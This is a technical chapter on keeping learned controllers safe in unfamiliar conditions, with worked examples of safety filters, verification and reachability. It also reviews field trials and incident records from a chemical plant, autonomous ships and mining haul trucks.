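False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose abnormal conditions occupy 1% of a voyage, and a detector catches 95% of abnormal seconds while raising a false alarm in 10% of normal ones. In an hour it gives about 34 correct warnings and 356 false ones, so about one in 11 is correct. Requiring several warnings in a row would help if the false ones were scattered, but not if they clustered during sharp turns.

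A detector that flags unfamiliar states can raise an alarm when there is no danger and miss a dangerous state that looks familiar. For example, a current of 0.65 m/s may be unfamiliar but is harmless to most ships, while a ship heading steadily towards another may have a normal speed, rudder angle and roll. The detector therefore cannot replace a check on the distance between the ships. Even a correct alarm helps only if the system can respond safely. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) adapted a simulated ship's controller to conditions outside its operational design domain, but the controller still broke a safety requirement in six of 20 variants.

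## Learned controllers outside their training conditions

The reactor networks by Beja-Battais and colleagues broke the power-tilt limit in a few per cent of ordinary runs when acting alone. Those runs used new demand schedules from the same random generator as the training schedules. In autumn 2026 the group also reported results for a kind of demand that was absent from the training data. Each network ran both alone and with a safety filter, a runtime check that blocks any proposed action it cannot show to be safe.

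### Reversed demand in a simulated reactor

The group trained four network designs from 20 random starting points each and ran all 80 networks through two sets of 48-hour simulations. The ordinary set has 500 runs. The shifted set has 175 runs, generated so that demand could reverse abruptly while power was already rising or falling, as when a grid operator plans an increase and then, within the last half hour, asks for a decrease instead. The group did not retrain the networks for the shifted set.

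The table shows the average share of runs in which the tilt stayed within its limit at every step.

| Design | Ordinary, alone | Shifted, alone | Ordinary, with filter | Shifted, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs together | 94.2% | 10.2% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| All inputs together, larger network | 93.6% | 11.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Slow, fast and demand inputs separate | 97.4% | 24.8% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
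| Separate, with uncorrelated features | 97.0% | 25.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Acting alone, even the best design broke the limit in about three-quarters of the shifted runs. Doubling the network's size made little difference. The random starting point mattered much more than in the ordinary runs. For the design with separate inputs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points across starting points in the shifted runs, compared with 0.7 in the ordinary ones. Two networks that performed almost identically in ordinary tests could therefore differ widely when demand reversed.

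### How the filter works

The filter adapts a method from *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023). At each one-minute step, it works like this:

1. The network proposes injections of boron or water for the next 30 minutes, with one rate for each ten-minute period.
2. A reactor simulation calculates the power tilt that would follow, minute by minute.
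3. If the tilt stays within the limit throughout, the controller uses the network's proposal.
4. If it doesn't, the conventional predictive controller searches for a better sequence, and the controller uses that instead.

The filter uses the predictive controller as its fallback. A 48-hour run has 2,880 one-minute steps, and the filter called the fallback at about 1.6% of them (roughly 45) in ordinary runs and 3.1% (about 90) in shifted runs. These few interventions can prevent many failures because a single bad minute is enough to make a run fail.

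The filtered controllers kept most of their saving in computing time in shifted runs. On average, they ran 6.8 times faster than the predictive controller in ordinary runs and 4.8 times faster in shifted ones. But the computer in a real plant has to finish even the slowest search on time, and Beja-Battais and colleagues expect it to be much slower than their workstation. The searches are also likely to come close together, just after demand reverses.

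The filter rejected proposals from all four designs at nearly the same rate, although some designs imitated the predictive controller better than others. Beja-Battais and colleagues infer that a few inherently hard situations cause most rejections. The filter made the designs similarly safe, but they still differed in how well they controlled the tilt. Control was scored by a total penalty based on how far the tilt strayed from its reference. In the shifted runs, this penalty was 14% higher than the predictive controller's for the filtered network with separate inputs and 26% higher for the smaller filtered network that took all inputs together.

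### Why some filtered runs still failed

The predictive controller kept all 175 shifted runs within the limit when it ran the plant itself, but an average of two or three runs failed when it served only as the fallback. A check that looks 30 minutes ahead can accept a sequence that is safe for those 30 minutes but leaves the plant in a bad position afterwards. Suppose the network's proposal passes the check with the tilt ending at 4.9%. A few minutes later demand reverses, and no permitted injection can keep the tilt below 5%. The predictive controller might never have let the tilt get so high if it had been acting from the start. Its perfect record comes from states it reached itself, so it is weaker evidence that the controller can keep the plant within the limit after taking over from a network.

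Control engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility, meaning that if a safe action exists now, one will also exist at the next step. They usually get it by requiring every accepted sequence to end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. Beja-Battais and colleagues state that computing such a set is not feasible for their reactor model, which has 22 state variables, some changing in under a second and others over hours.

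The predictive controller also has a perfect record because the group kept only test runs that it could complete. They don't say what share of abrupt reversals it can handle, so 98.5% is not the success rate for reversals in general. If the controller could handle only 80% of them, for example, the overall rate would be about 79%.

A separate test used 500 aggressive schedules that even the predictive controller could not follow within the limit. Acting alone, the networks exceeded the limit by 20% to 44% more than the predictive controller did. With the filter, the excess was practically the same as the predictive controller's. When aggressive demand also reversed abruptly, the networks alone exceeded the limit by 10 to 24 times as much as the predictive controller, and the filter again removed the difference. These results suggest that adding a network with the filter does not increase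 the excess when the predictive controller would also break the limit. But the tilt still broke the limit in all of these runs, so a separate protection system would have to act.

The 3,500 runs under shifted conditions amount to fewer than 3,500 independent tests, because all twenty networks share one design and ran on the same 175 demand schedules. If one network fails in three of its 175 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure probability is about 0.4% to 5%, assuming the schedules are a random sample.

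The most important limitation is that the filter checks each proposal with a simulation model of the reactor, and Beja-Battais and colleagues tested it on a simulated reactor. They acknowledge that the check depends on an accurate model. Their experiment changed the demand but not the physics or the equipment, so it shows how well the filter can handle the network's errors when the model is accurate.

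### Two experiments with a narrower range of conditions

Beja-Battais and colleagues state that the 1,000 test runs in their shorter companion paper are not strictly out-of-distribution, because the schedules come from the same distribution as the training schedules. Xenon levels and demand vary, but the plant stays the same. Even so, the paper's example of a failure suggests the weakness that the longer study measured. About 15 hours into the run, demand suddenly switches from rising to falling, and the network lets the tilt go past −5%.

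The companion paper describes a more cautious method, which starts the optimiser from the network's guess and checks every action against the limit. This method saves much less computing time than the filter, which skips the optimiser at more than 98% of steps in ordinary runs. The reactor model and the code belong to industry and are not public, so outsiders cannot easily repeat either experiment.

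Lee and colleagues gave the language-model reactor controller of December 2025 a starting power and a target, and it wrote a single command with positions, start times and speeds for two groups of control rods. The model received no readings during the manoeuvre, so it could not correct an error. This does not test feedback control in the usual sense, although Lee and colleagues call it closed-loop testing because a simulator carries out the command.

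The version with the most training data ended within 5% of the target power in 1,947 of 2,000 runs, or 97.4%. Its success rate was 86% for small changes of power and 100% for medium and large ones. Commands that moved both groups of rods at once succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. The score depends only on the final power, so a run could count as a success whatever happened to the power tilt during the run.

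All of those runs started with the rods in the same position, so Lee and colleagues trained another version on two starting positions, the original and its mirror image. It succeeded in 99.6% of runs from the original position and 90.3% from the mirrored one, where its largest error was 21.2%. Because half of its training data came from the mirrored position, this tests whether one model can handle two known conditions, not whether it can handle an unfamiliar one.

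The paper's figures for rare errors conflict. It gives the main model's worst error as under 2% in one place and its 99th-percentile error as 7.22% in another. The lower figure can't be right, because 53 runs missed the target by more than 5%. Lee and colleagues do not claim safety outside the training distribution and list explicit safety filters as future work.

### Making sure that a safe action remains

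A filter can give a stronger guarantee than the one in the reactor study if its fallback is simple enough to analyse. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes such a design. Its fallback is a linear feedback rule with limits on how strongly it can act. Before operation, a verification program proves that if the system is in a particular set of safe states, this rule keeps it there. During operation, the filter predicts the next state under the learned controller's action. It allows the action if that state is in the set and uses the fallback otherwise.

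The proof of safety assumes that the system is in the safe set now and shows that it will still be there after the next step. If the filter accepts the learned action, it has already checked that the next state is in the set. If the filter rejects the action, the earlier proof about the fallback guarantees that the next state is in the set. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the learned controller, so developers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof.

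The argument depends on an accurate prediction of the next state. The proof about the fallback applies to a neural network that approximates the system's behaviour, and the real system may behave slightly differently. The paper suggests adding a margin to cover the difference.

Other filters limit how quickly a system may approach danger. They use a control barrier function h, which is zero or more in safe states. For the orchard machine, h could be the distance d to a person minus the braking distance at speed v:

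h = d − v²/(2a),

where a is the hardest braking the machine can manage. A common rule is that h may fall no faster than αh per second. Take a machine moving at 2 m/s, 3 m from a person, with a = 2 m/s². Its braking distance is 1 m, so h = 2 m. At constant speed, h falls by 2 m every second. If α = 0.5, it may fall by only 1 m per second, and the filter has to brake at 1 m/s² or more. If α = 1, the machine may keep its speed for the moment.

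A small α makes the machine brake early and often, while a large α makes it brake late. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers usually set values like α by hand after training, which can make the filter far too cautious for the controller it guards. The researchers train the controller and these values together, and build the constraint into the network so that every output satisfies it. They tested the method in simulation and assumed that a valid barrier function was already available. If wet grass halves the machine's braking deceleration to 1 m/s², its braking distance is 2 m, and a barrier function that still uses 2 m/s² underestimates that distance by a metre.

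### Shields that work with probabilities

The methods above try to rule out danger completely, which may be impossible when people and ships move unpredictably. A shield, a filter that restricts which actions a learning program may take, can instead limit the probability of harm. It relies on a model of how likely each action is to lead to each situation. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier shields typically assume these probabilities are known, which is rarely true. Their shield estimates a range for each probability from data and uses the worst value in that range.

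Suppose the machine may have at most a 1% chance of hitting a person during a task. If a person gets close, the chance is 20% even with the best driving from then on, and otherwise it is 0.1%. The data show that keeping full speed leads to a close encounter with a probability between 1% and 3%. The worst case is

0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.1% ≈ 0.7%,

so the shield allows full speed. With less data, the range might be 0% to 10%. The worst case would then be about 2.1%, and the shield would make the machine slow down. More data narrow the range and give the controller more freedom.

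After each step, the shield updates how much risk is still allowed, so that a series of acceptable actions can't add up to an unacceptable total. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, within their model, the shield allows exactly the ways of acting that meet the safety target. They also found that shields built on single best estimates could fail to meet it. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and only if the environment behaves like the one that supplied the data, so samples from dry summer days give no valid range for a muddy slope in November.

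### When there is a safe state to fall back on

A filter has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. This is easiest for a work machine, because stopping removes most of the danger. Even then, the machine needs working brakes and ground that will hold it.

A reactor trip stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. This decay heat is about 6% of full power just after the trip and about 1% an hour later. For a reactor with 3,000 MW of thermal power, 1% is 30 MW, so cooling has to continue long after the shutdown. Holding a load-following controller's last injection constant isn't safe, because xenon can keep increasing the power tilt for hours.

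*GURU* (2026) proposes a reactor controller with a physics check that discards any action that would push the reactor past a limit on temperature or reactivity (how strongly the chain reaction grows or shrinks). Conventional protection then acts, and a human supervisor takes charge. The paper presents this check as a research target and reports no measurements of it in operation.

The best fallback for a ship in traffic depends on the situation. Slowing down gives the crew more time in open water, but in a narrow channel with a strong current, a ship that loses speed may also lose control of its heading. Handing over to the crew takes time. At 12 knots a ship covers about 370 m a minute, so if the officer needs two minutes to understand the situation, the system has to alert the officer at least 740 m before the last point where a manoeuvre would work.

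Vázquez and colleagues tried to adapt a ship's controller automatically when it leaves its operational design domain. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the domain into situations, such as "no large vessels, a few small ones, little time before a collision".
2. Estimate from tests how often each situation leads to each of the others, or to a failure.
3. During the voyage, update these probabilities and calculate the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations.
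4. If the chance is too high, block the worst situation and calculate again, up to a set number of blocked situations.

Blocking a situation means changing the model so that a ship entering that situation stays in it and never fails. On the water, this corresponds to a crash stop, in which the ship stops as fast as it can. The model therefore assumes that a stopped ship is safe, which may not be true in traffic.

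The requirements that the adapted controller met in 14 of 20 variants were very loose. They allowed the chance of a near-collision within 50 situations to be just under 95%, and the chance of having too little time to react to be just under 99%. A controller could meet both and still be far too dangerous to use. Vázquez and colleagues created the unfamiliar conditions by randomly changing the probabilities in the model, and they describe the results as preliminary. The experiment shows that the calculation can run and adjust a controller, but it provides very little evidence about safety at sea.

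### Proving limits on a network's output

Neural-network verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a range, including inputs that never appeared in training. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with lower and upper limits on the inputs and calculates limits on the outputs of each layer in turn.

Take an invented network with one input x, the power tilt in percentage points above its reference, and one output y, the boron injection in kilograms per second. It has two hidden units, each of which gives zero if its sum is negative:

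h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂.

The requirement is that y does not exceed 2.5 for any x between 0 and 1. Over this range, h₁ lies between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The largest difference these ranges allow is 3 − 0, so the calculation gives an upper limit of 3 for y and fails to prove the requirement.

That doesn't mean the network breaks it. The limit of 3 combines the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest h₂, which occurs at x = 0.5 or below. No single input produces both. The program can get a tighter limit by dividing the range:

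| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Limits on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

Every part now satisfies the requirement, so the proof is complete. An exact method would instead consider whether each unit is on or off. Here h₁ is always on. When h₂ is off, y = 2x + 1, which is at most 2. When h₂ is on, y = 2, so the true maximum is 2.

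With n units that could each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. If each of the four blocks in the reactor network with separate inputs has two hidden layers of 64 units, the network has 512 units and up to about 10¹⁵⁴ cases. Good verification programs avoid checking most of these cases, because many units are always on or always off over a small range of inputs.

How large a network a program can verify depends partly on the range of inputs. By the mid-2020s, programs could prove some properties of image networks with millions of parameters, as long as each pixel could change only slightly. Such a proof might show that a detector still finds a particular worker after a small change in brightness. It could not show that the detector finds every worker, because no written specification exists for that.

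### From one output to the whole control loop

The reactor could become unsafe even with a proven limit on each injection, because each action changes the reactor's next state. Reachability analysis accounts for these changes. It starts with a set of possible states, calculates limits on the controller's actions, uses a physical model to find every state that could follow, and repeats these steps from the new states.

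Suppose the tilt x lies between −1 and 1, the controller applies u = −0.5x, and random disturbances w lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The next tilt is

x′ = x + u + w.

If the program treats x and u as unrelated, it allows x to be 1 while u is 0.5, which makes the next limit 1.6. The limits then grow to 2.5 and 3.85, so the system seems to run out of control. If the program accounts for u's dependence on x, then x′ = 0.5x + w, and the limits shrink from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Tracking such relationships gives much tighter limits but requires more computing.

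Closed-loop proofs have therefore dealt with much smaller problems than proofs about single outputs. The systems in closed-loop proofs usually have about a dozen state variables or fewer, while the reactor model has 22 state variables, plus 30 values for future demand.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) works backward from a target region. It calculates sets of earlier states from which the system can safely reach the target, and trains a network on them. The study then enlarged the starting set by 10% or more and simulated 1,000 paths for each case to show that the network could also succeed from outside the original set. An optimisation-based controller failed from one such point. The result is encouraging, but the evidence outside the calculated set comes from simulation. Even if 1,000 random starts all succeeded, the failure probability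 could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

These proofs also depend on the physical model. In the example above, suppose the real plant makes the tilt grow by 60% at each step unless the controller acts. Then x′ = 1.6x − 0.5x + w = 1.1x + w, and the tilt can grow without limit. The proof is correct for the modeled plant but does not apply to the real one. Engineers can allow for this by proving safety for a range of plants. If the uncontrolled tilt can change by any factor from 0.9 to 1.2 at each step, the worst case is x′ = 0.7x + w, and the limits still shrink. A wider range covers more real plants but makes safety harder to prove, and engineers need measurements to decide how wide it should be.

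### Four kinds of rare condition

"Outside the training conditions" covers several different problems, and a safeguard that solves one may do nothing about another.

| Kind | Example | Most useful safeguard | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen input | A worker in a rain cape unlike any in the training images | A second sensor that works on a different principle | Both sensors miss the person |
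| Unseen combination | Demand reverses while the reactor's power is rising | A filter that simulates each proposal, with a fallback | No safe action remains |
| Degraded equipment | A pump delivers less than the controller orders | Fault detection that updates the filter's model, or a fallback that doesn't need the pump | The fault develops faster than anyone can detect it |
| Changed physics | Ice on deck makes a ship top-heavy | Wide limits on model error, lower speed, and protection that responds to direct measurements | The change exceeds the limits |

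An action filter gives little protection when a detector receives an input unlike its training data. The orchard machine's barrier function needs the distance to the person. If the detector finds nobody, the filter has no distance to use and will allow full speed. An out-of-distribution detector might flag the strange image, but a bumper that cuts the power on contact does not depend on recognising the cape.

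The reactor experiment belongs in the second row. The networks were trained on rising and falling demand, but not on such an abrupt switch between the two. Simulating each proposal works well here because the equations that describe the reactor still hold. If the system is small enough, reachability analysis can also cover every combination within stated ranges.

Degraded equipment makes the filter less reliable. Suppose the tilt would reach 6% without an injection. The filter calculates that the proposed injection will reduce it by 1.4 points, to 4.6%, and accepts the proposal. If the pump delivers only 70% of the assumed flow and the effect shrinks in proportion, the reduction is 0.98 points and the tilt reaches 5.02%. Calling the predictive controller wouldn't help, because it uses the same pump and assumes the same flow.

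When a system's physical behaviour changes, the learned controller, the filter and the fallback may all be wrong in the same way. A top-heavy ship leans further in a turn, so an evasive manoeuvre could be dangerous even if every model predicts that it is safe. Protection that measures the hazard directly is less prone to this error. A limit on the measured angle of heel still works when the stability model is out of date, provided the ship can ease the turn in time.

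Engineers can often tell an unseen combination from the last two kinds by comparing the model's predictions with what happens next. If demand follows a new pattern but the measured tilt still matches the simulation, the filter's check remains meaningful. If the tilt drifts from the prediction, the filter is no more trustworthy than the network, and the plant should move to a more cautious mode. But this comparison takes time. A weak brake may go unnoticed until the machine has to stop, so operators need to test it before anyone is in the way.

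## Trials on real assets and operating records

A trial on the real asset includes conditions that a simulator may model inaccurately, such as worn brakes, wet roads and tired operators. It also puts people and equipment at risk, so developers usually give a learned controller authority in stages.

### From silent running to control

In silent running, the controller receives live sensor readings and calculates what it would do, but its output goes only to a log. Engineers learn whether it copes with real noise, missing readings and delays, and how often it disagrees with the operator. Because the operator is still running the plant, the log doesn't show what would have happened with the controller in charge. Suppose a controller would raise the liquid level in a tank by 0.2 percentage points too much at every adjustment. In silent running each error looks harmless, because the operator sets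 the actual level and the controller's next calculation starts from there. If the controller operated the valve and nothing corrected the drift, the level would be 5 points too high after 25 adjustments.

At the advice stage, operators decide whether to carry out each suggestion. Engineers can see how the plant responds to the suggestions operators accept, but not how it would have responded to the ones they reject, which experienced people thought were wrong. If operators accept 99% of the advice and the plant runs well, the dangerous suggestions may all be in the other 1%.

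The controller then operates the equipment itself, within narrow limits and with conventional protection ready to act. For the first time, its errors affect its next readings. Engineers can count how often it reaches a limit, the protection acts or the operator takes over. If those counts stay low, the engineers may widen the limits. But wider limits let the controller reach new states, so the earlier hours of operation are only partial evidence that it is safe within them.

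When a person takes over, nobody finds out what the controller would have done next. Suppose a ship spends 1,000 hours under automatic control without passing dangerously close to another vessel, and the crew takes over 20 times. If none of the takeovers was necessary, the failure-free bound from earlier puts the rate of dangerous passes below one in 333 hours. If five of them prevented a dangerous pass, the best estimate for the system without its crew is one in 200 hours, and if all 20 did, it is one in 50. The accident log is the same in all three cases. Engineers can estimate how many takeovers were necessary by replaying each one in a simulator with the controller left in charge, if the simulator is accurate for that situation.

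### A learned controller in a chemical plant

A controller that learned by trial and error went through most of these stages at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It operates a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The automation company Yokogawa ran the trial with the chemical company JSR, whose synthetic rubber business has since become ENEOS Materials (Yokogawa, 2022). Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers hadn't managed this, partly because rain or snow could change the temperature suddenly.

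The developers trained the controller on a simulator of the plant. They compared its decisions with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then with live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. The controller operated the valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. During that time the plant produced nothing outside the quality limits, and nobody took over manually.

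In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. If they had stopped it, the log would contain several interventions against a controller that, as far as anyone can tell, was working properly. Takeovers can therefore overstate a controller's failures as well as hide them, so engineers need to record the reason for each one.

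Rule-based limits restricted what the AI controller could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time, so the controller was never responsible for safety. The better the AI performs, the less often the interlocks have to act, and a trial in which they rarely act gives almost no evidence about how well they work.

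The controller ran for 840 hours without a failure, all in winter, which supports a bound of one failure in 280 hours. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it then ran for most of a year, through temperature changes of about 40°C, and used about 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model, an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference. Four years of continuous running without a failure, about 35,000 hours, would support a bound of one failure in 16 months. Supporting the failure rate required for SIL 1, the least demanding integrity level, would take 34 years of running without a failure.

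The same controller may not have run for all four years. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the company modified the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. Both accounts can be true if the old model would still have worked, but then the trial's 840 hours were run on a version the plant no longer uses. Staff were also building a further version to hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. Changing the model is sensible, and the operators can return to the previous version if the new one disappoints, but an assessor has to start a new count of hours each time the model changes.

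A larger successor operates at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers work together to remove acid gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar approach, in which the controllers were trained on a simulator and introduced in three phases while the plant's existing safety functions stayed in place. Detailed evaluation was under way when the article appeared. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports that use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%. These savings are a good reason to want the controllers, but data on how often they reached their limits, set off an alarm or had to be switched off would be more useful for judging safety.

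### Ferries and cargo ships

The ferry that Vatle and colleagues stress-tested in simulation, milliAmpere 2, carried about 1,500 members of the public in September 2022. It made 400 crossings of a canal in the centre of Trondheim over three weeks. The collision-avoidance method in the simulation study, which isn't learned, draws a region around each nearby boat and uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find speeds that keep the ferry out of those regions.

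Even if all 400 crossings were free of failures, they would support an upper bound of only one failure in 133 crossings. At 19 crossings a day, a ferry with that failure rate would fail about once a week. An assessor also can't simply add the simulated runs to the real ones, because Vatle and colleagues tested an earlier version of the navigation system. In June 2023, a company that grew out of the research launched a commercial ferry, MF Estelle, in Stockholm with the transport company Torghatten. The Trondheim crossings provide some evidence about that ferry too, but it is a different vessel and operates in different waters.

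Japan's MEGURI2040 project has moved from trials to regular service with much larger ships. According to the Nippon Foundation (2025), which finances the project, ships navigated autonomously in early 2022 in the congested waters of Tokyo Bay and on a voyage of about 750 km from Tomakomai to Oarai that took more than 18 hours. The Nippon Foundation (2026) reports that four ships then passed inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026: the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and Hokuren Maru No. 2, which carries vehicles and trailers. The 135 m Genbu sails between Kobe and Tokyo, stopping at Osaka, Nagoya and Yokohama, according to the Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026).

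The Nippon Foundation calls this service equivalent to Level 4, a term borrowed from road vehicles. Its *Japan’s 1st RORO Autonomous Vessel Certification* (2026) defines the level as fully autonomous navigation in a designated area, under certain conditions, without human intervention. A ship may spend much or little of a voyage within that area and those conditions, which make up its operational design domain. Neither "Level 4" nor "autonomous" indicates whether any of the software is learned.

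The Olympia Dream Seto shows why the date a ship enters service is a poor starting point for counting its hours of autonomous operation. Familiarisation voyages began in December 2025, and the crew can switch to manual control in case of danger, according to The Nation Thailand's *World's 1st autonomous passenger ship to start service in Japan* (2025). Science Japan describes a demonstration in calm water in which the ferry detected a ship ahead and went around it. The operator planned to make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew knew the system better. Until then, the crew operates the ferry conventionally for many of its hours at sea. Staff in two shore centres can also support several of the project's ships at once, as the Nippon Foundation notes, so an assessor would need records of their interventions as well as the crew's.

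People on board also help in ways that are not counted as takeovers. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or radio calls from other ships. If an officer hears a foghorn and radios the other ship to keep clear, the automatic system may then face an easy encounter, which is recorded as its own success. The same article reports that the container ship Zhi Fei completed the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage. That proves such a voyage is possible, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed on half its voyages would have had an even chance of completing this one.

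### Accidents with autonomous mining machines

Autonomous haul trucks in mines have run for far more hours than the Yokkaichi controller. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, cites a count of 1,070 of these trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. If each ran for 6,000 hours that year, the fleet ran for 6.4 million hours in total, about 180 times as many as the Yokkaichi controller could have run in four years. A central system assigns each truck its route, and the truck brakes if its sensors detect an obstacle. Drivers of other vehicles nearby have a screen that shows the path each truck is about to take.

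However, much of this record concerns conventional software. A supplier quoted in North American Mining's *Issues in collision avoidance* (2025) says many existing systems are rules-based and move a truck along a defined route. Their record is better evidence about how automation works around people, over radio links and on rough roads than about learned components.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents with automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021. Of these, 53 involved haul trucks and eight involved drill rigs. In the most common kind, a manually driven vehicle entered a truck's path. This happened 18 times, and seven of those incidents ended in a collision. Ten trucks lost traction on wet roads, and another ten incidents began with a mechanical or electrical fault. The table lists seven of the Western Australian incidents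 and one from New South Wales. Its last column classifies them based on the investigators' or the review's descriptions.

| Incident | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Truck and water cart collide, August 2014 | A new turning loop was live in the control system but not marked on the ground | Procedures |
| Truck and water cart collide, March 2016 | The truck's view of the cart was impaired, and the cart's driver misjudged the gap | Sensors, human judgement |
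| Drill enters an area where people work, May 2018 | The drill's updated boundary was wrong | Procedures (data entry) |
| Truck hits another that a worker has just restarted, October 2018 | The restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position | Communications |
| Truck reverses into a parked truck, February 2019 | The wireless link dropped out and came back | Communications, possibly conventional software |
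| Truck slides into another in heavy rain, March 2019 | The system could not tell that the road was slippery | Missing sensor, procedures |
| Bulldozer reverses into an excavator, May 2019 | No collision avoidance was running, and the supervisor was busy with another machine | Procedures, supervision |
| Two trucks drive off as workers board them, December 2019 | Workers misunderstood why the trucks had stopped | Communications, procedures |

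None of these accounts lists a learned component as a cause, but one can't be ruled out because the regulator's summaries often leave the technical cause open. In October 2018, for example, an autonomous drill hit a parked vehicle and the mine suspended the rest of the fleet to test its hazard detection, but the summary does not explain why detection had failed.

The collision of August 2014 began when a control room operator sent a truck around the new loop at night. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, detected the water cart too late to stop. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* traced the accident to poor control over changes to the road plan. It also found that the cart's driver, who suffered minor injuries, was not fully aware of the truck's path despite the screen in his cab. A better obstacle detector might have reduced the damage, but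 marking the intersection would have given the driver a chance to avoid the collision.

Rain can make the trucks lose traction, and more training data for a person detector would not fix that. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, loss of traction accounted for 27% of autonomous truck incidents. A driver sees rain and slows down, but the trucks depend on people to set lower speeds for wet sections of road. Sometimes a truck suddenly detected an object, even one as harmless as tumbleweed, braked hard and slid out of its lane. When two trucks collided in heavy rain in March 2019, one was travelling at 27 km/h and the other at 14 km/h. The state's code of practice advised mines to suspend work in adverse weather but gave no specific guidance on heavy rain, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub*.

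The bulldozer accident at the Wilpinjong coal mine is the clearest test of human supervision as a safeguard. A trainee operator was watching three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station, with large camera views of the selected machine and small ones of the others. While he was looking for a fault on one, another reversed into an occupied excavator. It kept driving toward its programmed position for about 14 seconds, hitting the excavator repeatedly, and stopped only after it lost traction and triggered a fault. The excavator's driver was not hurt. The cameras had shown the danger, but the only thing keeping the two machines apart was a rule that people should stay out of the bulldozer's lane.

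### Machines that stop and start again

Stopping protects people only while the machine stays stopped, and several mining incidents happened when one started again.

In the near miss of December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two trucks stopped. The trucks were still connected, but other vehicles nearby had lost their links, and the system was keeping the trucks away from them. Everyone assumed that the trucks themselves had lost communication and could not move on their own. As two workers went to board them, someone deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. This cleared the trucks to move, so they sounded their horns twice and drove on. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* notes that the trucks were in "exception mode", in which they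 are unsafe to approach, and that the workers had not noticed the indicator lights.

In February 2019, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when its wireless link failed. When coverage returned, it detected a parked truck behind it and waited, but then reversed into it. Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree at least in part, saying that some kind of communications error must have occurred. In Queensland, an excavator driver left his cab during a loss of communications. The link returned while he was on his way back, and an autonomous truck damaged the excavator before he could move its boom, as Mining Monthly's *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* reports.

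A test that ends when the machine has stopped would miss all three. STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, would be more likely to find them because it includes checking whether an order could end too soon. Here the order was to stay still. A trial of the orchard machine should therefore continue after the emergency stop, to check that the machine waits until a person who can see the area restarts it.

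### Comparing incident rates

Mining companies publish some of the few incident rates measured against operating hours. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, Rio Tinto counted about 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones. The tenfold difference is hard to dismiss, but they caution that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia and may differ from the others in more than their trucks. Autonomous sites also control who may enter and what equipment their vehicles carry, so the comparison reflects how the mines are run as well as whether a program or a person drives the trucks.

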